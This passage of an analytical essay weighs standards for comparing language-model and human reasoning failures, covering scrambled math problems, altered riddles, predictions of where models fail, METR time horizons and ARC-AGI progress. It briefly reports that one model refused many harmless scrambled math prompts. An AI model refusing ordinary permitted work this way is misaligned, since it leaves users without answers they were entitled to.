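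Golikov and colleagues applied the same idea to the models of 2026, using problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. They scrambled the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, such as by reversing every word, writing the problem in a zigzag or alternating its words with those of another problem. The prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, but downloadable models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some kinds of scrambling.

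Those losses are harder to interpret than the ones on Alice's family. Unscrambling text is an auxiliary demand in a test of mathematical reasoning, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens. They say a person with pen and paper could easily decode the problems, which is plausible, but copying out a long zigzag without an error takes some care. Claude Opus 4.6 did badly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts.

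### Why people fail short problems

People can fail even problems of one or two sentences. Almost everyone in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment got the question about the stew wrong. Such failures should be rare if limited memory and attention caused all human slips.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports another such failure. The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

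| | Real riddles | Riddles without the trick | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

Removing the trick from the riddles lowered the models' scores by 34 points and raised people's by 30. In about 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models invented a clever reading that the question didn't need. The better a model could recite an original riddle from memory, the less likely it was to solve the altered one, so memorization seems to have been part of the problem. People missed half of the original riddles even though they had no time limit and could write things down, many because the unusual reading didn't occur to them.

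So the second step of the argument for absolute robustness is too simple. People fail through habit and expectation as well as through overload. When habit or expectation is the cause, either they lack the abstraction or they have it and don't use it, for reasons unrelated to memory. If people can have an abstraction and not use it for such reasons, a machine with a large memory could do the same.

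The riddles also show that an overall score can hide differences, since people and models averaged only two points apart but had opposite strengths. None of the nine models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, used extended reasoning, so the results probably understate what they can do. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% overall even without it.

### The charge of a double standard

Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for holding nonhumans to an inflated human standard. He had animals in mind, as when a researcher concludes that only people have an ability because an animal failed a test that many people would also fail.

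In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, the Guardian ran a version of Marcus's essay under a headline about AI systems that break down over "puzzles a child can do". A child can solve the puzzle with a few disks, but so could the models. They failed with more disks, at sizes where Marcus himself says many people fail.

The charge of a double standard mostly doesn't apply to Marcus's own argument, because he openly asks more of machines than of people. It applies only when someone uses a model's failure to meet that higher standard to argue that people have an ability models lack, without independent evidence that people's performance dropped for a different reason.

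In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that, by reasonable standards, artificial systems with general intelligence already exist. The demand that models and people be treated equally is central to their case. They start by defining such a system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous). They point out that we infer intelligence in other people from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. They say current models have provided more such evidence than we demand of any individual person. They also don't think that confident falsehoods disqualify a model, since people have false memories and biases.

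The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments that treating people and machines differently can be good reasoning. When a person solves a problem, we also know a human brain produced the answer, and we have some idea from our own case of what that involves. He compared this to a shopper who can identify fruit at a glance but should look harder after learning that someone has been making convincing fakes. On this view, the same score can support different conclusions about a person and a machine.

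Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters, but his argument does not support the absolute robustness standard. When another commenter asked whether performance alone could convince him that a machine was intelligent, he said no, because a large enough table of answers could produce the same performance. So even a machine whose score never dropped on altered items would not persuade him. Someone who holds this view should say that they object to the machine's origin and workings, rather than present a 30-point drop as the decisive evidence.

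Other critics objected to the commentary's comparison with people. Elisa Freschi argued that models make entirely different kinds of mistakes from people, so human false memories don't excuse the facts that models invent. Kenny Easwaran questioned the assumption that people have general intelligence. The commentary sets that doubt aside as too remote from most discussion of AI, but it matters here because people might not meet a strict enough standard for generality.

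### Defining abstraction, relying on a system, comparing minds

Much of the disagreement comes from using one standard for different purposes. Defining abstraction as absolute robustness gives odd results. A ten-line program for the Tower of Hanoi would have the abstraction because its accuracy never drops, while a mathematician who loses track at move 90 would not. Chen and colleagues make the related point that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic. Perfect robustness on one task shows little more than that a system has a reliable method for that task.

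Under a more workable definition, a solver would have an abstraction if it has a general method and its failures come from obstacles that researchers can identify and remove. By that definition, the Hanoi collapse is inconclusive. GPT-4's answers about Alice's family are still strong evidence against it having the abstraction, because the problem was short and the obvious obstacles didn't cause its errors.

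The absolute standard makes much more sense for someone deciding whether to rely on a system. An engineer who needs 1,023 correct moves isn't helped by knowing that people would also get them wrong. Marcus's comparison with a calculator is fair here, and so is his warning that success with six disks may create false confidence about eight. But the engineer should test the system as it will run, with code if available. Claude's refusals would count as failures in such a test, though they aren't evidence about its mathematical ability. A human baseline becomes relevant again if the alternative is to give the job to a person, since a system that makes some errors may still be the better choice.

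Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, suggest asking whether a model's reasoning is "human-level" rather than "human-like". They accept that such reasoning is brittle and differs from human reasoning, but deny that a different process must be worse. A test that only models take can't show whether their reasoning is human-level, however cleanly it isolates their mistakes. The riddle experiment comes closer because it also tested people, but the people had unlimited time and the models had no extended reasoning. A fairer version would let both reason without a time limit.

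## Which standard best predicts what a model can do

Saying that a model lacks an abstraction implies that it will fail other problems that need the same abstraction. This prediction can be about how an existing model will do on untried tasks or about models that don't exist yet. A standard could help with one kind of prediction and be useless for the other, because a released model mostly keeps its weaknesses, while developers can train its successors on whatever it got wrong.

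### How people guess where a model will fail

Most people who use a model predict what it can do by trying a few questions, looking at the answers and deciding what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern behind these decisions the human generalization function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), the belief a person holds, after seeing model *f* answer question *x′*, that *f* will answer another question, *x*, correctly.

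These beliefs matter because they affect which questions the model gets. An ordinary benchmark has a fixed mix of questions, and a model's score on it is

Σ *p*(*x*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *t* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p*(*x*) is the share of the test that question *x* makes up. For a model in use, the sum becomes

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of questions that people choose to give this particular model. A better model can then perform worse, because people may give it different questions.

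Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Both get all arithmetic right and all single-variable calculus wrong, but only the second can do multivariable calculus. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of question, the first model scores 33% and the second 67%. Suppose a user tries both, correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly concludes that the second can do any mathematics. If the user then asks each model only the kinds of question it seems able to answer, in equal numbers, the first gets 100% right and the second still gets 67%.

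Given 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives 100 right answers, and the second gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model is worse for the user only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalize. Participants saw a benchmark question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task. Participants did not change their estimate for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers focused later rounds on pairs likely to change it.

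BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict when people would change their minds. Given two pairs of questions, one that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right scored 60%. People's generalizations are therefore fairly regular, whether or not they are correct.

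### When the stakes are high

Vafa and colleagues then compared these beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. For each question, they calculated

*y* · *b* + α · (1 − *y*) · (1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the belief that it will be right, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. They scaled the total to run from 0 to 1. Someone with a given α should use the model only when *b* is at least α / (1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means a threshold of 99%.

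| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.499 | 0.386 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the lower threshold and worst at the higher one. A large model answers more questions correctly, so people who see it give a right answer expect more right answers, including on questions it will get wrong. For example, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters worked out where one soccer player ended up after some position swaps, then failed an almost identical problem.

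The reversal at high stakes is small. When α is 99, the score consists almost entirely of people's doubt about questions the model gets wrong. Every model scored near 0.38, which means people still gave it roughly a 60% chance of answering such questions correctly. The comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the gap of 0.013 between Alpaca and GPT-4 could be due to chance. The steady fall across the three sizes of Llama 2 is somewhat better evidence of a trend.

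The score also doesn't measure the models' accuracy on questions people would really give them, because someone who requires 99% confidence and has only 60% would not use the model. The beliefs are BERT's estimates from a survey that didn't name any model. The study shows that people are bad at telling which questions a model will get wrong, and gives only weak evidence that larger models make this worse.

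Even so, predictability is a better argument for humanlike errors than any claim about what abstraction requires, because people could delegate safely to a model that failed only where they expected it to. But the soccer problems also support testing for absolute robustness. A test with small variations of each problem would have exposed the inconsistency before anyone relied on the model, whereas comparing the model's average score with the human average would have missed it.

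### Errors on easy problems

People would be better at predicting what models can do if models mostly failed on problems that people find hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, checked whether this holds for 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, using addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They scored each problem's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people that participants expected to fail it.

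Almost all the models did worse on problems that were harder on this scale, but the models also kept making mistakes on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest problems in any of the five areas, after allowing for guessing in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on problems of medium or high difficulty. It came close to a safe region only in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

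Human difficulty therefore predicts a model's success on average, but models can still fail problems that people find easy. Zhou and colleagues call this mismatch "difficulty discordance". It makes parity a weaker predictor, because a model can match people's overall score on a mix of easy and hard problems without matching their score on the easy ones. People also can't be relied on to catch the errors, because participants who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on problems they considered easy. They were reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

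The title's claim that models became "less reliable" does not mean that they got worse at the tasks. Newer models gave more right answers, but they also gave wrong answers where older models had given none. Often the older models had just produced text that didn't address the question, rather than sensibly declining to answer. Users who would have noticed these non-answers are worse off when wrong answers replace them.

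None of the 32 models was trained to reason at length or had external tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but described these examples as anecdotal. The examples show that the mismatch still existed in 2024, but not how common it was or whether it persists in the models of 2026.

### Whether humanlike errors make a model predictable

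If a model's errors resemble people's, we can use human results to predict the model's. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, the model that best matched people was gemma-4-12b, a downloadable model from Google. Across 22 combinations of category and question format, its preference for the right answer had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. Human accuracy therefore accounts for about 79% of the variation in that preference.

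But gemma-4-12b got only 61% of the questions right, fewer than people did. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 both beat people but matched people's answers less closely. On this test at least, human errors were a worse guide to the models someone would want to use. This may not be true in general, since accuracy and similarity to people had a weak positive correlation among the vision models Athreya and Malladi tested.

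Similarity to humans on one set of tasks may also not extend to another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of language models in place of participants in psychology and social science, which relies on that similarity extending to new tasks. Researchers often show that a model reproduces some known human results and then treat its answers to new questions as a substitute for human data.

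One study that Hullman and colleagues discuss compared models' results with those of 156 published experiments. The best-performing models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. However, models also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human experiments had found none. Some of those effects may be real but too small for the original experiments to detect. Still, someone who checked only the experiments that found effects would have greatly overestimated how well the models could stand in for people.

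This is evidence against using the humanlikeness standard to predict what a model can do in general. When a model makes the same errors as people, that helps predict how it will do on similar items, but researchers still have to test whether the match holds on different ones.

### Predicting from what a task demands

Lexin Zhou, who led the work on difficulty mismatch, also led a project that forecasts a model's success from the demands of each question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, used 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and identifying relevant information. The method has three steps:

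1. GPT-4o reads a question and rates it from 0 to 5 on each scale, following written instructions with examples. It also estimates how hard the answer would be to guess.
2. The model under study answers 16,108 such questions, taken from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
3. A statistical predictor learns which combinations of ratings go with success for that model. It can then forecast success on a new question from the ratings alone.

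For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. An ability of 4.5 means that it should solve about half of the questions at that level. A typical problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, needs only levels 2 and 1 in these abilities. Problems in OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad-level questions, need levels around 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Its ability profile predicts both scores, which taken separately might lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason.

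Zhou and colleagues tested the forecasts for 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1. Each result below is the chance that the predictor ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, averaged over the models with more weight on the more accurate ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would a forecast based only on a model's average accuracy, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

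| Questions to forecast | From rated demands | From a language model trained on the question text | From a numerical summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks like those already seen | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predict no better than a language model that reads the questions. They do better on unfamiliar tasks, where the other methods probably rely on wording that no longer means the same thing. A value of 0.747 is useful, but it means the predictor ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order.

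The averages obscure weaker results for reasoning models. In the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the value for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while the value for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers suggest that their collection has too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. That is plausible, but the method was still least reliable for the kind of model that now leads the field.

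Two of the scales are relevant to disputes about altered items. "Atypicality" measures how unusual a question is, and so how unlikely a model is to have memorised it. "Volume" measures how much work a question requires. Getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, though it requires no more mathematics, and adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi has a similar effect. If a model's success falls as atypicality rises while every other demand stays the same, the model has the kind of weakness the absolute robustness standard is meant to detect. In this collection, unusual questions also tended to be demanding in other ways, so the two effects are hard to separate without items designed for the purpose.

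This method uses people mainly as a unit of measurement. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can solve a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. The researchers did not test thousands of people to confirm these proportions. The method does not require a model to do as well as people or to fail where they do, and the researchers deliberately avoid assuming that human and artificial abilities have the same structure.

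### Human working time as a scale of difficulty

To forecast what later models can do, researchers need a scale that still works as models improve. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model works.

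*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* sets out the calculation. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the human time, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. In the standard version,

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^β

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls on longer tasks. Suppose *h* is one hour and β is 1. A 15-minute task then has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success, and a four-hour task has a 20% chance. So the same model has a horizon of an hour at 50% reliability and only 15 minutes at 80%.

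This measure again uses human performance to set the scale, but doesn't require models to match it. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people 27 hours, so it isn't equal to a person who reliably finishes them. It may also work far more quickly.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming the formula above. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those that take two. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

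The human timings also add uncertainty. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

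The growth rate is much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how quickly horizons double. But if METR gave its harder tasks to its better workers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average expert, which could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

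### What the trend predicted

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. METR needed the new tasks because most of the original ones had taken people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026).

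These figures allow a check of earlier forecasts. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the historical rate gives about seven hours by November 2026, and the 2025 rate gives about 23. The reported 27 hours is close to the second projection and almost four times the first. The comparison is approximate because the tasks changed in between.

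Forecasts that the trend would slow have been less accurate so far. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reported that time horizons were growing tenfold per year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026.

The trend also covers only certain kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how models did on tasks in METR's update that depend on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable software tasks does not predict how well a model will do on 27 hours of research.

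None of the three standards produces a forecast like METR's, because each compares a model with a fixed requirement: the human score, the human way of failing, or no drop in performance. METR's method measures how far each generation of models gets on one scale. It needs human data to place the tasks on that scale, and a bad human baseline would distort the results, but the forecast comes from comparing successive models.

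### How quickly the ARC gaps closed

The ARC-AGI tests give the clearest record of large gaps between people and models. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder coloured-grid puzzles. In May 2025, François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to explore game-like environments and work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced this test in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and leading models scored under 1%. The November 2026 scores are from two articles by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

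| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1% | 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | No early score | 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra |

Models went from solving almost none of ARC-AGI-2 to solving almost all of it in 18 months. On ARC-AGI-3, their scores rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, without the adapted set-up.

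The gap between models and people correctly predicted that the models of the time would fail similar puzzles, but it was almost useless for predicting how long the failure would last. In March 2026 the gap was 99 points, yet by November it was clear that language models had not been far from this kind of learning.

Part of the reason is the floor effect. A score near zero doesn't show whether a model is close to solving the puzzles or far from it. If most puzzles on a test are about equally hard, a moderate improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. Changing the difficulty of the test can also shift a model's score sharply. The small Qwen model scored 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard one, though the two versions differ mainly in how much reasoning they require.

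Developers may also work to close a gap between people and models because it is well known. ARC's designers look for tasks that people can do and models can't, and a low score on a prominent test gives developers a clear target. ARC answers can also be checked automatically, so such tasks are suitable for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

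Whether success can be checked may therefore predict how soon a gap between models and humans will close better than the size of the gap does. The ARC gaps were about as wide as they could be, and they closed quickly. METR's staff still found no model-designed evaluation useful. These few cases were not chosen to test the idea, but they fit it better than they fit a forecast based on the size of the gap.

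### What a closed gap says about the older model

GPT-6.2 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-2 does not show that researchers were wrong about o3. The two models were trained differently, and o3 may have lacked an ability that its successors acquired.

To overturn the earlier diagnosis, someone would have to show that the older model could have succeeded. Webb and colleagues tried to show this for GPT-4 by letting it run code on the rearranged-alphabet problems. A similar test would give o3 a better set-up for ARC-AGI-2 without revealing the rules. If its score rose from 3% to 60%, the test conditions would mostly explain the original failure. If it rose only to 5%, the diagnosis would look sound, however well later models did.

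GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and 100% in another, which shows how much the set-up can matter. The difference could come from removing an auxiliary demand or from adding help with the puzzles themselves, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

The later results do refute the broader claim that systems of this general kind could never do well on such puzzles. Critics and defenders of a model should therefore say whether their claims are about the model, its whole type or the method that trained it. High scores also don't settle the disagreement between the standards, because a current model could solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 with rules that people wouldn't use, as o3 sometimes did on ConceptARC, and still lose accuracy if someone recoded the colours.

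### A regression that would compare the standards

Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues compare human parity, similar errors and size of drop as rival predictors. A study could do so by measuring all three on one collection of tasks and checking which best predicts success on another.

Suppose 15 models take the same altered test, on which people lose 28 points. Subtracting 28 from each model's drop doesn't change the models' order, so the drop compared with people can't rank them any better than the drop itself, and the same is true of accuracy. A human baseline can improve the forecast only across different families of task, because people do well on some and badly on others.

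The study would therefore need many families, such as letter strings, digit matrices, belief stories and arithmetic in unusual bases. For each model and family, researchers would measure four things:

- *A*, the model's accuracy on the original items
- *D*, its drop on one set of altered items
- *H*, people's drop on the same altered items
- *S*, the model's error consistency with people

They would then alter the problems in a different way, test the models again and fit

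log odds of success = *a* + *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*H* + *b*₄*S*

with allowances for differences between models and between families. In the letter-string family, for example, *D* might come from rearranged alphabets and the new test from problems that use symbols. If large drops are a warning, *b*₂ will be negative. The standards then make different predictions about the other terms:

| Standard | Prediction |
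|---|---|
| Parity | *b*₃ is equal and opposite to *b*₂, so only the drop in excess of people's matters |
| Absolute robustness | *b*₃ is zero, so people's drop adds nothing |
| Humanlikeness | *b*₄ is positive, so humanlike errors predict success even after accounting for the rest |

Suppose a model drops 30 points where people drop 28. If parity is right, the model should do almost as well on the new items as an equally accurate model that showed no drop on a family where people showed none. If absolute robustness is right, it should do as badly as any other model with the same accuracy and a 30-point drop.

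The number of families matters more than the number of models. People's drop, *H*, has one value per family, so testing 50 models on 20 families still gives only 20 values of *H*. With 20 families, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be unlikely to arise by chance, compared with about 0.28 with 50 families.

Researchers would also have to leave out families where a floor effect could hide the drop. The new items should be unpublished, so that no model has trained on them. Researchers could test both kinds of forecast by fitting the equation to models released before a certain date, then applying it first to new tasks for those models and then to models released later. For the later models, they would have to forecast *A*, *D* and *S* too, perhaps from the trend across earlier models, because using the new models' own scores would reveal part of the result being predicted.

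The comparison should also include rated demands. If they predict success better than all four measurements, none of the three standards would be the best predictor. Zhou and colleagues' collection would be a reasonable place to start, since it already covers 63 tasks. It would need altered versions of the questions. It would also need answers from people working under the same conditions as the models, which have not been collected before for most of the questions.
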